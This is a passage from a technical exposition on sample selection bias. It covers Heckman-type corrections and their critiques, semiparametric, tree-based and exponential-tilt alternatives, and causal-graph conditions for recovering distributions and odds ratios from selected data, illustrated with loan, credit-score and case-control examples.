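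| Without an instrument | −5 to 5 | 0.95 (0.05) | −0.77 (0.09) |

Each row is a single simulated data set, so the standard errors are more informative than the estimates. Removing the instrument nearly tripled the standard error of the slope and left ρ almost undetermined. Widening the range of the index more than restored the lost precision, because λ bends sharply between the values where almost nobody enters and those where almost everybody does.

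Critics of the correction rely on simulation designs like the one in the second row. *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique* (Puhani, 2000) surveys such studies, and *Assessing Heckman's Two-Step Estimator* (Giles, 2012) quotes its conclusions almost in full. Puhani found the two-step estimator particularly inefficient when ρ is large and many outcomes are missing, which is when a correction is most needed. He recommends regressing λ on the other regressors before choosing a method, and using plain regression or a two-part model if the R² is very high. A two-part model predicts selection and the outcome among selected cases separately.

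Defenders of Heckman's model reply that some of the simulations were unfair to it. *On the Choice Between Sample Selection and Two-Part Models* (Leung and Yu, 1996) showed that the collinearity problem was much worse when the regressor ranged from 0 to 3 than when it ranged from 0 to 10. Drawing regressors from a narrow range creates the collinearity that critics then blame on the estimator. This is a fair point about the simulations, but it helps an analyst only if the regressors in the real data have a wide range.

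Puhani's advice also needs care when the aim is prediction. Ordinary regression is "robust" in that its estimates vary less, and they may well be closer to the truth in a small sample. But they are still biased for the whole population, however large the sample. In the example above, if the model is exactly right, the corrected slope becomes more accurate on average than the uncorrected one at roughly 700 selected cases.

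Collinearity also makes non-normal errors harder to detect. According to *On testing sample selection bias under the multicollinearity problem* (2005), when collinearity is bad, non-normal errors can look like severe selection bias in maximum likelihood estimates.

### Mroz's re-analysis

Mroz's results are more favourable to Heckman's correction than one would expect from a study often cited as evidence that selection models are fragile. Mroz set out to explain why estimates of how married women's working hours respond to wages varied so much. At a wage of $4.50 an hour, the published estimates of the effect of an extra dollar ranged from 499 fewer hours a year to 1,462 more, and both extremes came from Heckman's 1976 paper.

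The measured wage was annual earnings divided by hours, so errors in reported hours also distorted the wage. Mroz therefore replaced the measured wage with one predicted from other characteristics, and tested whether past work experience should be one of them. He estimated each version without a correction for selection, with two-step corrections under three error distributions, and with the Tobit model. In the Tobit model, as in Heckman's original theory, a single equation determines both whether a woman works and how many hours. The table gives the coefficient on the log wage, in hours per year, with standard errors in parentheses.

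| Correction for selection | Experience left out | Experience included |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 (220) | 672 (217) |
| Two-step, normal | 64 (227) | 122 (225) |
| Two-step, lognormal | 110 (223) | 161 (226) |
| Two-step, logistic | 66 (226) | 157 (217) |
| Tobit | 261 (357) | 4,097 (1,094) |

Mroz found that the choice of distribution hardly mattered. He rejected the Tobit restrictions, but not the two-step correction, which relaxes them. With the correction, the estimated wage effect was similar whether or not experience was included. It depended heavily on that choice without the correction, because women with a strong taste for work had worked more both in the past and in 1975.

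Mroz found no evidence of selection bias when he left experience out and considerable evidence when he included it. The correction also made some coefficients much less precise. With experience left out, each child under six was associated with 337 fewer hours of work without the correction (standard error 131) and 183 fewer with the normal two-step correction (standard error 408).

Twenty-seven of the versions Mroz estimated passed his tests, and the largest wage effect among them was about 40 hours a year per dollar. He warned against treating these as 27 separate confirmations, since they all used data on the same women.

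### Replacing λ with an unknown function

If the analyst doesn't trust the normal distribution, the obvious step is to let the data determine the shape of the correction. Econometricians call any term that absorbs the link between selection and the outcome error a control function, and λ is one example. Semiparametric selection models keep the linear outcome equation but replace ρσλ with an unknown function g of the chance of selection p:

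E[y | x, w, S=1] = xβ + g(p).

Winship and Mare describe two ways to estimate it. Whitney Newey approximated g with a series of simple terms, such as powers of the selection index, and added more terms as the sample grew. James Powell removed g by comparing pairs of selected cases. For cases i and j,

yᵢ − yⱼ = (xᵢ − xⱼ)β + g(pᵢ) − g(pⱼ) + noise.

If two cases have the same chance of selection, their g terms cancel, and the difference in outcomes depends only on the difference in features. Exact matches are rare, so the method gives more weight to pairs with similar chances. Hyungtaik Ahn and Powell also dropped the probit model and estimated each case's chance of selection as a weighted average of S among cases with similar covariates.

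These methods need an instrument. If x is a single feature and the probability of selection, p, rises steadily with it, two cases with the same p also have the same x. Then xᵢ − xⱼ is zero, and comparing the two cases gives no information about β. The normal model avoids this problem only because it specifies the curvature of λ in advance.

Semiparametric estimators still assume that the unknown correction, g, adds to xβ and depends on the covariates only through p. They also cannot identify the intercept, because any constant in the outcome equation either cancels when observations are differenced or merges with g. The analyst can then predict the difference between two people's earnings, but not the level of either person's earnings.

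Later, Mitali Das, Newey and Francis Vella (2003) also let the outcome equation take an unknown shape, replacing xβ with a function m(x). This makes the instrument even more important, because without it m could reproduce any pattern that g produces. The overall level remains undetermined for the same reason as before.

Researchers have tried several of these estimators on Mroz's data. Winship and Mare report that when the first step was still a probit model, the semiparametric results were generally similar to Heckman's, with slightly larger standard errors. This supports the defence that normality was not the main problem in that sample. When both steps were nonparametric, some coefficients changed markedly, and the standard errors grew so large that the data fit a very wide range of results. An analyst who drops the remaining assumptions too can only put bounds on the answer.

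### Identification from cases almost certain to be selected

One way to recover the missing intercept is to use cases whose chance of selection is close to 1. Almost none of their outcomes are missing, so selection causes little bias. In the normal model with ρσ = 5, the bias is 0.3 at an index of 2 and 0.02 at an index of 3. Toomet and Henningsen point out that the bias disappears at high values of the index under a wide range of error distributions, not only the normal. Econometricians call this method "identification at infinity" because the bias reaches zero only as the index goes to infinity.

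The simulation with a wide range of feature values worked well without an instrument because nearly every case with a value above 2 entered the sample, so the true line could be estimated directly from those cases. Extending that line to cases with little chance of selection requires the relationship to stay linear. In the loan example, the officer lends to everyone in the higher income band, so the repayment rate of 85% there is correct. Using it to infer the rate in the lower band requires an assumption about how repayment varies with income.

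A strong enough instrument makes that assumption unnecessary. If some officers approve practically everyone in both bands, their borrowers give the correct repayment rate for each band. Few data sets contain such officers, and the analyst also has to decide how close to 1 an officer's approval rate must be. Loosening the cut-off keeps more cases but brings back some of the bias.

### Trees in place of linear equations

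*Type 2 Tobit Sample Selection Models with Bayesian Additive Regression Trees* (O'Neill, 2025) brings Heckman's standard selection model, also called Type 2 Tobit, closer to current machine learning by replacing both xβ and wγ with sums of many small decision trees. Each tree splits the cases by their covariates and adds a constant for each group. A prior distribution keeps the trees small, and the method averages its predictions over many sets of trees that fit the data.

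The basic version keeps the jointly normal errors. A second version allows skewed or heavy-tailed errors by drawing them from a mixture of normal distributions, and the data influence the number of distributions in the mixture.

Each simulation used 2,500 training cases and 500 test cases and was repeated 10 times. The table shows errors in predicting the outcome for all test cases, selected or not, when the true outcome equation was nonlinear. Errors are scaled so that ordinary regression trees, trained on selected cases without a correction, have an error of 1.

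| Method | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.45 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear selection model | 2.35 | 1.54 | 0.99 |
| Tree-based selection model | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| Tree-based selection model with smoothed splits | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.31 |

The correction helped a great deal when selection on unobservables was strong, and barely hurt performance when there was no such selection. The linear selection model corrected for selection but used the wrong outcome equation, and it did worse than uncorrected trees unless ρ was very high. When the true equations were linear, a linear model designed to ignore irrelevant variables did best.

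A simpler approach is to add λ to smoothed trees as an ordinary input. In another simulation, on treatment effects, O'Neill found that these trees predicted the effects on the outcome about as accurately as the full model.

These results depend on favourable conditions. The first simulation included an instrument that accounted for most of the variation in the selection index, and O'Neill says that excluded variables need a large effect on λ to separate selection from the outcome equation. Trees can approximate λ, so its curvature no longer helps to separate them. Without an instrument, the spread and skewness of outcomes among selected cases still provide some information if the model assumes normal errors, but a flexible error distribution can reproduce those patterns too. The simulations did not include the version with flexible errors, so they provide no evidence that it works. Later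 simulations with neural networks test the value of an instrument more directly.

### Exponential tilts for outcomes with two values

Another recent method does without both normal errors and a known instrument. Maity (2025), in *Estimation with missing not at random binary outcomes via exponential tilts*, models how the unselected cases differ from the selected ones, for outcomes such as repayment that are either 1 or 0. The assumption is that

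p(x, y | S=0) = exp(α_y + β_y·t(x)) × p(x, y | S=1),

where t(x) is a list of summaries of the features that the analyst chooses, and α and β can differ between the two outcomes. The exponential factor is the "tilt". It reweights the approved applicants until they resemble the refused ones, and a separate factor for each outcome allows selection to depend on repayment itself.

Nobody observes y for refused applicants, but the bank does have their features. Adding the equation over both outcomes gives

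p(x | S=0) = exp(α₁ + β₁·t(x)) p(x, 1 | S=1) + exp(α₀ + β₀·t(x)) p(x, 0 | S=1).

The bank can estimate everything in this equation except the α and β coefficients. Maity chooses the values that bring the right-hand side closest to the observed features of refused applicants. The method therefore needs a censored sample, as Heckman's does.

One group of identical applicants is not enough to determine the tilts, as the lower income band in the loan example shows. The repayment rate there is 84% for approved applicants and 66% for refused ones, so the correct tilts are 0.66/0.84 = 0.79 for repayment and 0.34/0.16 = 2.13 for default. But the bank knows only that 0.84 times the first tilt plus 0.16 times the second must equal 1. Setting both tilts to 1, which would mean no selection bias, also satisfies that equation. Applicants with other features supply more equations, but these help only if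 the tilts vary with x in the way the model assumes.

Even then, there may be more than one answer. In Maity's counterexample, the features of refused applicants form two bell-shaped clusters, one for each outcome. An analyst can identify the clusters from the data and still not know which one contains the applicants who would have repaid. Maity gives a condition that rules out this ambiguity and that an analyst can in principle check in the observed data. It holds if the log-odds of repayment among approved applicants are a quadratic function of t(x). It fails if they are linear, as in an ordinary logistic regression on t(x), because the two clusters' labels can then always be swapped.

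So the method again relies on curvature, this time in the outcome model for selected cases. If the curvature is slight, the estimates will probably be as fragile as Heckman's are without an instrument. The form of the tilt is also an assumption about unobserved outcomes, and checking that the coefficients are unique doesn't show that the form is right. Maity nonetheless presents the method as an alternative to assumptions that the observed data cannot verify, such as the choice of an instrument.

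Maity tested the method on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background is often a misleading clue to the type of bird. With the labels hidden in the target population, the method predicted about as well as a gold standard. In the simulations, estimates that used the tilts directly as importance weights could be unstable. Maity therefore also proposed an estimator that combines the weights with an outcome model and is robust to certain errors in the tilt.

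## What can be recovered from a selected sample and a causal graph alone?

Every correction described so far restricts the form of something unobserved by assuming normal errors, an additive control function or an exponential tilt. Bareinboim and colleagues impose no such restriction and rely instead on a correct causal graph.

A single d-separation test on the causal graph determines whether P(y | x) is s-recoverable from the selected data alone. If the graph passes, P(y | x) equals the corresponding frequency among the selected cases, so no correction is necessary. Otherwise, correction requires more data or stronger assumptions.

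### The definition of s-recoverability

Let V stand for all the variables in the graph except S. The selected data supply P(v | S=1), the joint distribution of those variables among the selected cases. P(y | x) is s-recoverable if, for every two distributions P₁ and P₂ compatible with the graph,

P₁(v | S=1) = P₂(v | S=1) > 0 implies P₁(y | x) = P₂(y | x).

A quantity is s-recoverable if any two models that fit the graph and produce the same distribution of selected data also give the same value for that quantity. One pair of models that produces the same distribution but gives different values is enough to show that the quantity is not s-recoverable.

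A distribution is compatible with a graph if it has all the independences that follow from d-separation. It may have others too, because an arrow allows one variable to affect another but doesn't require it to.

The definition of s-recoverability treats P(v | S=1) as known exactly, as if the sample were infinitely large, so it doesn't address the precision of estimates. An s-recoverable quantity can be hard to estimate from a few hundred cases. Likewise, Heckman's model without an instrument determines the coefficients in principle but may estimate them very badly.

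### A single test

Theorem 1 of the 2014 paper states that P(y | x) is s-recoverable if and only if X d-separates Y from S.

One direction takes two lines to prove. If X blocks every path between Y and S, then Y is independent of S given X in every distribution compatible with the graph, and so

P(y | x) = P(y | x, S=1).

The selected data determine the right-hand side, so two models that agree on those data agree on both sides. The bank that lends on income alone is an example of this case.

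The equation above fails when a path is open, and Bareinboim and colleagues proved that no other formula can then produce P(y | x) from the selected data. This needed a proof because failing a separation test does not always rule out other methods. For example, the backdoor criterion is a standard separation test for whether adjusting for certain variables gives the effect of X on Y. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that an effect that fails this test can sometimes be calculated in another way.

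### The smallest counterexample

The smallest graph that fails the test is X → Y → S, where selection depends only on the outcome. Bareinboim and colleagues show that P(y | x) is not recoverable in this graph by constructing two models that produce the same selected data but differ in P(y | x).

In the selective model, X and Y are independent coin flips, so Y=1 has probability 0.5 whatever the value of X. Selection takes 80% of the cases with Y=1 and 20% of those with Y=0. In the random model, Y=1 has probability 0.8, and selection takes half of all cases regardless of Y. With 1,000 cases, the two models compare as follows.

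| | Selective model | Random model |
|---|---|---|
| All cases with Y=1 | 500 | 800 |
| All cases with Y=0 | 500 | 200 |
| Selected cases with Y=1 | 400 | 400 |
| Selected cases with Y=0 | 100 | 100 |
| Share with Y=1 among selected cases | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| True P(Y=1 \| x) | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The model with random selection fits the graph because an arrow from Y to S allows Y to affect selection but does not require it. An analyst who sees 400 selected cases with Y=1 and 100 with Y=0 therefore cannot tell whether the true probability of Y=1 is 0.5 or 0.8, and a larger sample would only reproduce the same proportions. In general, if cases with Y=1 are selected at rate α and cases with Y=0 at rate β, a true probability of 0.5 appears as α/(α+β) in the selected sample.

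The graph and the selected data are compatible with every true probability of Y=1 strictly between 0 and 1. Selection multiplies the odds of Y=1 by α/β, and the observed odds here are 4 to 1. If α/β is 16, the true probability is 0.2, and if α/β is 1/4, it is 0.94.

Even a censored sample would not help in this example. Each model leaves out 500 cases, and X=1 in half of them. This split is the same in both models because X has no effect on Y. If X affected Y, the features of unselected cases could help to determine the selection rates, but those features count as external data, and Theorem 1 covers only the selected data.

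### Extending the proof to every graph

The general proof is in Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference (Supplemental Material)*. It builds a similar pair of models for any graph in which X fails to separate Y from S:

1. Take a model P₁ that fits the graph and in which selection depends on Y, given X, along some open path.
2. Delete the arrows into S to get a second model, P₂, in which selection is random. Set P₂(v) equal to P₁(v | S=1), so that the two models agree on the selected data.
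3. Choose the probabilities in P₁ so that P₁(y | x) differs from P₂(y | x).

Only the variables along the open path matter. The proof turns all the others into independent coin flips, which the graph allows.

The proof must still show that step 3 works for every kind of open path. If Y affects S through a chain of other variables, each extra link shrinks the difference between the two models by a factor of five, given the probabilities in the proof, but never eliminates it. If Y and S share a cause, reversing the arrows between that cause and Y gives a graph with the same independences, so the argument about chains applies. The last kind of path has a collider at X, so holding X fixed opens it. A separate numerical example covers this case.

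When a path is open, P₁(y | x) and P₂(y | x) differ for almost all choices of the probabilities, because they are equal only if the probabilities satisfy an exact equation.

According to the paper, the result also holds for graphs with unmeasured common causes, so a graph with a dashed arc between Y and S fails the test. Heckman's wage problem has such an arc, as does the loan example when the officer's impression is not recorded.

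### Five graphs

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the theorem with graphs that all contain the arrow X → Y and differ in what drives selection.

| What drives selection | Is P(y \| x) recoverable? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| X only | Yes | X blocks the path X → S |
| Y only | No | Nothing blocks Y → S |
| Both X and Y | No | Nothing blocks Y → S |
| A cause of X, such as age | Yes | X blocks the path from that cause to Y |
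| A cause of X, when X and Y also share another cause | No | Holding X fixed opens a path between the two causes |

If a quantity can't be recovered when selection depends on Y alone, it also can't be recovered when selection depends on both X and Y, because the graph with both arrows allows for the case where X has no effect on selection. For the same reason, adding an arrow to a graph never makes an unrecoverable quantity recoverable.

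The last row is surprising because neither the outcome Y nor anything that causes Y other than through X affects selection. Z, a cause of X, drives selection, and L is a cause of both X and Y. The open path is S ← Z → X ← L → Y, with a collider at X.

Suppose X is a credit score, which is either high or low. Thrift (L) raises both the score and the chance of repayment, while family wealth (Z) raises only the score. Half of all people are thrifty and, independently, half come from wealthy families. Scores are high for 90% of people with at least one of these advantages and for 10% of people with neither. Thrifty people repay 90% of the time and others 30% of the time, whatever their scores. A lender's records include 80% of people from wealthy families and 20% of everyone else.

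Among all people with high scores, 69% would repay, but in the lender's records the figure is 63%, because the records contain too many people whose high scores reflect family money. Holding the score fixed introduces this bias. Wealth and thrift are otherwise unrelated, so the overall repayment rate is 60% in both the records and the population. Adding a feature to a predictor can therefore create selection bias where there was none.

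Adding another feature can remove the bias. If the lender records family wealth, X and Z together separate Y from S, and Theorem 1 applies with both as features. In both the records and the population, high scorers from wealthy families repay 60% of the time and other high scorers repay 84% of the time.

### When the outcome is an ancestor of selection

The answer depends on which features the analyst chooses. A corollary in the 2014 paper partly settles whether any choice will work. It uses a node's ancestors, the variables from which a chain of arrows leads to that node.

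Let A be the set of variables reached by tracing arrows backwards from S and stopping on each path at the first ancestor of Y. The selected data determine the joint distribution of Y and its ancestors outside A, given A, if and only if Y is not an ancestor of S.

In the loan graph, A contains income and the trait the officer notices, because both affect approval directly and are ancestors of repayment. Repayment is not an ancestor of approval, and P(y | x, w) is recoverable. In the credit-score example, A contains only family wealth, because nothing else affects selection.

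If Y is an ancestor of S, as when graduates with higher earnings report them more often, no set of causes of Y can block the directed path from Y to S, because the variables between them all come after Y. A variable on the path can block it. Suppose high earners report more often only because they stay in touch with their old school. Then the probability of high earnings given the usual features and contact with the school is recoverable. But contact with the school is a consequence of earnings, so it would not be available for predicting a new applicant's earnings.

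The supplement turns this reasoning into a procedure that lists recoverable distributions. The procedure removes S from the graph, then removes the non-ancestors of Y from the bottom upwards, each time adding the removed variable's direct causes to the list of variables to hold fixed. It must stop when it reaches a variable that Y affects directly. An analyst could run it before training to see which features would make an uncorrected predictor valid, but it doesn't account for which features will be available when the predictor is used.

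### Odds ratios and case-control studies

Epidemiologists often select people by outcome on purpose. In a case-control study, they recruit people who have a disease (the cases) and people who do not (the controls), and compare the two groups' past exposure to some risk factor. If the disease is rare, this is much cheaper than following a random sample until enough people fall ill.

The graph for such a study is X → Y → S, so P(y | x) is not recoverable. The researchers decide what share of the sample has the disease, so the sample contains no information about P(y). One measure of association, the odds ratio, can still be recovered. It is the odds of the outcome when X=1 divided by the odds when X=0, where the odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p).

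Suppose the true probabilities of the outcome are 0.6 when X=1 and 0.3 when X=0, and selection again takes 80% of cases with the outcome and 20% of those without.

| | X=1 | X=0 | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Selected cases | 0.857 | 0.632 | 0.226 | 1.36 | 3.5 |

Selection multiplies the odds in both groups by 0.8/0.2 = 4, raising them from 1.5 to 6 in one group and from 0.43 to 1.71 in the other. The factor of 4 cancels in the odds ratio.

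The odds ratio also stays the same if X and Y change places, so it is enough for selection to be independent of either one given the other. Didelez, Kreiner and Keiding (2010), in *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling*, set out the condition in terms of graphs. For binary X and Y, the odds ratio among cases with the same covariates C is unaffected by selection if and only if

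S is independent of Y given X and C, or S is independent of X given Y and C.

Only the first of these independences would make P(y | x, c) recoverable.

Their main example is a case-control study of hormone replacement therapy and transient cerebral ischaemia, a temporary shortage of blood to the brain. The researchers matched the controls to the cases by age. With age, smoking and medical history held fixed, the odds of the condition were 1.90 times as high for former users as for women who had never used the therapy, and 2.07 times as high for women taking oestrogen alone. For women on combined therapy, the ratio was 1.29, but this estimate was too uncertain to rule out no association.

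If the graph is right, these ratios hold for the whole population from which the women came. However, the study can't give any woman's risk of the disease, or the odds ratio for age, because the matching gave cases and controls similar ages. Didelez and colleagues also show that the analysis has to hold the matching variable fixed even if that variable is unrelated to the exposure. Selection depends on age, and age becomes associated with exposure once disease status is fixed, because both affect the disease.

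### Selection through a consequence of the exposure

In *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference*, Bareinboim and Pearl (2012) extended the result to graphs in which no single separation is enough. They derived a condition for recovering the odds ratio and proved it necessary and sufficient.

The analyst first finds a set of variables that makes selection independent of X given Y, or of Y given X. The selected data then give the odds ratio between X and Y with those variables held fixed. Next, the analyst removes the extra variables one at a time. A variable can be removed if it is independent of X given Y and the remaining variables, or of Y given X and the remaining variables.

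Bareinboim and Pearl's two-page 2011 summary, also called *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference*, uses the example of a 1970s dispute about whether oestrogen causes endometrial cancer. Oestrogen can cause vaginal bleeding, and women who bleed are more likely to see a doctor. Critics argued that studies therefore included too many oestrogen users and overstated the effect.

For example, suppose 80% of oestrogen users bleed and 20% of non-users do. Suppose also that a study includes 90% of the women with cancer who bleed, 30% of the women with cancer who do not, and 10% of the women without cancer. The study would then include 78% of the cancers among users but only 42% of those among non-users, and a true odds ratio of 3.5 would appear as 6.5.

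Among women who bleed, however, the study includes 90% of those with cancer and 10% of those without, whether or not they took oestrogen. The sample odds ratio for that group is therefore correct. In the graph, bleeding is also independent of cancer given oestrogen use, so the odds ratio among women who bleed equals the odds ratio for all women.

That last step depends on there being no arrow from cancer to bleeding, which is questionable because bleeding is a common, well-known symptom of endometrial cancer. The mathematics is sound for the graph as drawn, but with the arrow added, bleeding is no longer independent of cancer given oestrogen use, or of oestrogen use given cancer, so the analyst can't remove it.

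*A simple criterion for controlling selection bias* (2013) replaced the search with a faster test. The odds ratio cannot be recovered if the graph contains certain paths. If it contains none of them, one d-separation test determines whether the odds ratio can be recovered, in time proportional to the size of the graph.

If X and Y both have arrows directly into S, no set of adjustment variables will remove the selection bias. *Causal inference to detect selection bias in road safety epidemiology* (2016) reaches this conclusion for graphs in which both the exposure and the outcome affect entry into the data.

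### What the odds ratio gives a classifier

If selection depends only on the outcome, it multiplies every case's odds by the same constant, for example 4. This doesn't change the order of the odds, so a classifier trained on the selected data ranks new cases correctly. In a logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds as a linear function of the features, the slopes are right and only the intercept is wrong, by ln 4 = 1.39.

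The probabilities themselves are wrong, and so are any decisions that rely on them. A bank that needs an 80% chance of repayment to break even needs odds of 4 to 1. If a model's odds are four times too high, the bank should lend only when the model predicts at least 16 to 1, or about 94%.

To correct the predictions, the user needs the constant. Engineers who chose the selection rates can calculate it. If they train a fraud detector on every fraudulent transaction and a random 1% of the legitimate ones, the model's odds of fraud are 100 times too high, and a predicted probability of 50% corresponds to a true probability of about 1%. When nobody knows the selection rates, the constant has to come from external data, such as the overall frequency of the outcome. Bareinboim and Pearl note that the distribution of X in the population is also enough to recover the difference and ratio of the two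 probabilities.

A weaker result doesn't require binary or categorical variables. Didelez and colleagues prove that, under the same independence conditions, X and Y are associated given the covariates in the selected data if and only if they are in the population. An analyst can therefore use the selected data to test whether a feature is associated with the outcome given the covariates, even when the strength of that association can't be recovered.

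If selection depends on the outcome and also on some features, the constant varies with those features. The model ranks cases correctly when they share the same values of those features, but not across groups with different values. For example, if a bank's approvals depended on income and repayment prospects, a model trained on the approved loans could rank applicants correctly within each income band but wrongly across bands.

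None of these results helps with the original loan example, because neither independence condition holds. Income affects approval directly, and the officer's unrecorded impression links approval with repayment. The repayment rates for the two income bands are 85% and 75% in the population, which gives an odds ratio of 1.89, but 85% and 84% among borrowers, which gives an odds ratio of 1.08.

### The conditions behind the theorem

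The definition requires every combination of values to have a positive probability among the selected cases. If a lender never funds anyone with a credit score below 662, its loan data violate this condition, and d-separation can't supply the missing repayment rates for people below that score.

The results are for discrete variables, and the counterexamples use binary ones. The easy direction also holds for continuous variables because it relies only on independence.

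S also has no arrows leading out of it, so entering the sample can't change anything else in the graph. That would be false for a survey whose questions changed people's behaviour. In the loan example, it holds only because Y means whether an applicant would repay if given a loan. If Y meant whether an applicant pays other debts, it could well depend on whether the loan was refused.

The most demanding condition is that the graph be correct. The two models in the smallest counterexample produce identical selected data, although the outcome affects selection in only one of them. No test on those data could therefore show whether the graph should have an arrow from the outcome to selection. Bareinboim and colleagues say that observational data can reveal selection bias in special cases, but that this is rare. They concede that knowing the selection process is a lot to ask of a scientist.

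Some algorithms learn partial graphs from data and allow for selection. Chen and Mooij (2026), in *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias*, give a method for using such graphs to calculate causal effects within the selected population. To calculate effects in the target population, an analyst still needs to know how cases entered the sample.

### What "complete" means

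Bareinboim and colleagues call Theorem 1 complete because, if its test fails, no method can recover P(y | x) from the selected data and the graph, however large the sample. Hünermund and Bareinboim explain that when a complete algorithm finds no answer, the only way to get one is to strengthen the assumptions.

A quantity is recoverable without further assumptions only if the selected data determine it under every set of equations consistent with the graph, however irregular. If an analyst can rule out some of those equations, the data may determine a quantity that was not recoverable before, because there may no longer be two models that imply the same selected data distribution but give different values for the quantity.

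*Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification* (Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for identifying the average effect of a treatment in the whole population when selection may depend on the outcome. The analyst first specifies which distributions of outcomes, treatments and selection are possible. The selected data then determine the average effect if and only if all permitted models that produce the same selected data also have the same average effect. This is the same kind of requirement as s-recoverability, applied to a smaller set of models.

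In one of their examples, selection is all or nothing, as when a data set includes everyone with an income below a ceiling and nobody above it. The graph Y → S fails the test in Theorem 1, and the missing region also violates the condition on positive probabilities. Qiu and colleagues assume that the logarithm of the probability density is a polynomial, as it is for the normal distribution, and that no unmeasured variable affects both treatment and outcome. Two polynomials that agree over any range of values agree everywhere, so the shape of the distribution below the ceiling determines its shape above. Inferring the missing incomes depends entirely on the polynomial assumption, which the selected data can't test above the ceiling because they include nobody there.

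## What does unbiased data on some variables add?

When X does not separate the outcome from selection, the selected data alone cannot determine P(y | x), but combining them with data from outside the sample sometimes can. For example, a lender may still have the application forms of people it refused, or a researcher may have a census. These sources don't contain the missing outcomes, but they can be enough if they cover the right variables.

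Bareinboim and colleagues extend the definition of s-recoverability to this setting. Let M be the variables in the selected data and T the variables in the external data. P(y | x) is s-recoverable if any two models that fit the graph and have the same P(m | S=1) and the same P(t) also have the same P(y | x).

### Recovering the 75%

Theorem 2 of the 2014 paper gives a condition under which external data solve the problem. There must be a set of variables C that, together with X, separates Y from S. The selected data must include X, Y and C, and the external data must include X and C. Then

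P(y | x) = Σ_c P(y | x, c, S=1) P(c | x).

The proof starts from the law of total probability: P(y | x) is the average of P(y | x, c) over the values of C, weighted by P(c | x). Since Y is independent of S given X and C, P(y | x, c) equals P(y | x, c, S=1). The selected data therefore give P(y | x, c), and the external data give the weights P(c | x).

In the loan example, C is the officer's impression, W. Suppose the bank records it for every applicant, including those the officer turns down. In the lower income band, 90% of the borrowers who impressed the officer repaid, as did 60% of those who didn't. Half of all applicants impressed the officer, so the repayment rate for the whole band is

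0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.75.

The loan book alone gives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.84, because 80% of the borrowers had impressed the officer. Both repayment rates are correct, so the error comes only from the weights. In the higher band, the same calculation gives 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.85, which matches the loan book because the officer lent to everyone there.

The bank needs some loans to applicants who impressed the officer and some to applicants who didn't, but it doesn't need to know the officer's approval rates or how any refused applicant would have behaved. If the officer had refused everyone who failed to impress, the bank could not have estimated the 60%, however much data on impressions it had.

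### Choosing what to measure

The direct causes of selection always work as C if the analyst can measure them, because S is independent of everything else in the graph once they are fixed. If the outcome is itself a direct cause of selection, this requires measuring the outcome in the whole population, which the method is meant to avoid. But C doesn't have to contain any cause of selection.

In the earlier credit-score example, 69% of high scorers would repay, but the lender's records gave 63%. The open path was S ← family wealth → score ← thrift → repayment. Holding either wealth or thrift fixed blocks this path, so external data on either variable are enough to recover the 69% figure.

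| Variable measured | Group | Share of all high scorers | Repayment rate among high scorers in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | Wealthy family | 64% | 60% |
| Wealth | Other | 36% | 84% |
| Thrift | Thrifty | 64% | 90% |
| Thrift | Not thrifty | 36% | 30% |

Each pair of rows gives an average of 69%, so the lender can choose whichever variable is cheaper to measure, as long as it appears in both the lender's records and the external data.

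Searching for a suitable set by trial and error would be slow, since even 20 candidate variables have about a million subsets. Theorem 3 replaces the search with a single test. The test uses every variable that appears in both data sets and is an ancestor of X, Y or S, excluding X, Y and S themselves. A suitable set exists if and only if these variables, together with X, separate Y from S.

The test ignores variables that are not ancestors of X, Y or S because they are never needed to block a path, and holding one fixed can open a path if it is a collider. The set that passes the test may be larger than necessary, so an analyst who has to pay for a survey can use existing algorithms to find a minimal set, one from which no variable can be dropped.

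### When the external data omit X or cover Y

Theorem 2 requires external data on X and C together, such as wealth broken down by credit score. If C separates both X and Y from S, the overall distribution of C is enough:

P(x, y) = Σ_c P(x, y | c, S=1) P(c).

Family wealth meets this stronger condition because it is the only cause of selection in the example, so the lender needs to know only that half of all people come from wealthy families. Thrift doesn't meet the condition, because scores still depend on wealth among equally thrifty people. To use thrift, the lender would need data on thrift and scores together.

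Sometimes the overall frequency of the outcome is known instead, as with many diseases. If selection depends only on the outcome, P(x | y) is the same in the sample and the population, and Bayes' rule turns it into P(y | x). In the earlier case-control example, the true probabilities of the outcome were 0.6 when X=1 and 0.3 when X=0. Suppose half the population has X=1, so that 45% of people have the outcome. In the sample, X=1 for 66.7% of people with the outcome and 36.4% of those without it. Then

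P(Y=1 | X=1) = (0.667 × 0.45) / (0.667 × 0.45 + 0.364 × 0.55) = 0.6.

### Is the condition necessary?

Suppose the only variables that separate Y from S appear in the selected data but not in the external data, so the weights P(c | x) are missing. An analyst could try to recover the weights by the same method, using a second set of variables, and a third if the second is also missing from the external data. Bareinboim and colleagues put these steps into a recursive procedure that can also split a joint distribution into parts and recover each one.

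Theorem 4 shows that if the external data include X but not Y, the procedure succeeds only when Theorem 2 would already have worked with some set of variables measured in both the biased and the external data. The extra steps therefore recover nothing new. For example, a lender with external data on wealth but not thrift could use wealth to recover the distribution of thrift, then use thrift to recover the repayment rate. But adjusting for wealth directly would give the same answer.

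Theorem 4 covers only the operations in that procedure, and Bareinboim and colleagues state that it does not prove Theorem 2's condition necessary. A problem that fails Theorem 2's condition may therefore still have a solution, unlike one that fails Theorem 1's.

External data can help even when no suitable C exists. In the case-control example, suppose the analyst knows that half the population has X=1 but doesn't know how common the outcome is. Nothing separates Y from S, because Y affects S directly. But X=1 for 66.7% of people with the outcome and 36.4% of those without it, so the overall figure can be 50% only if 45% of people have the outcome. The analyst can then apply Bayes' rule as before.

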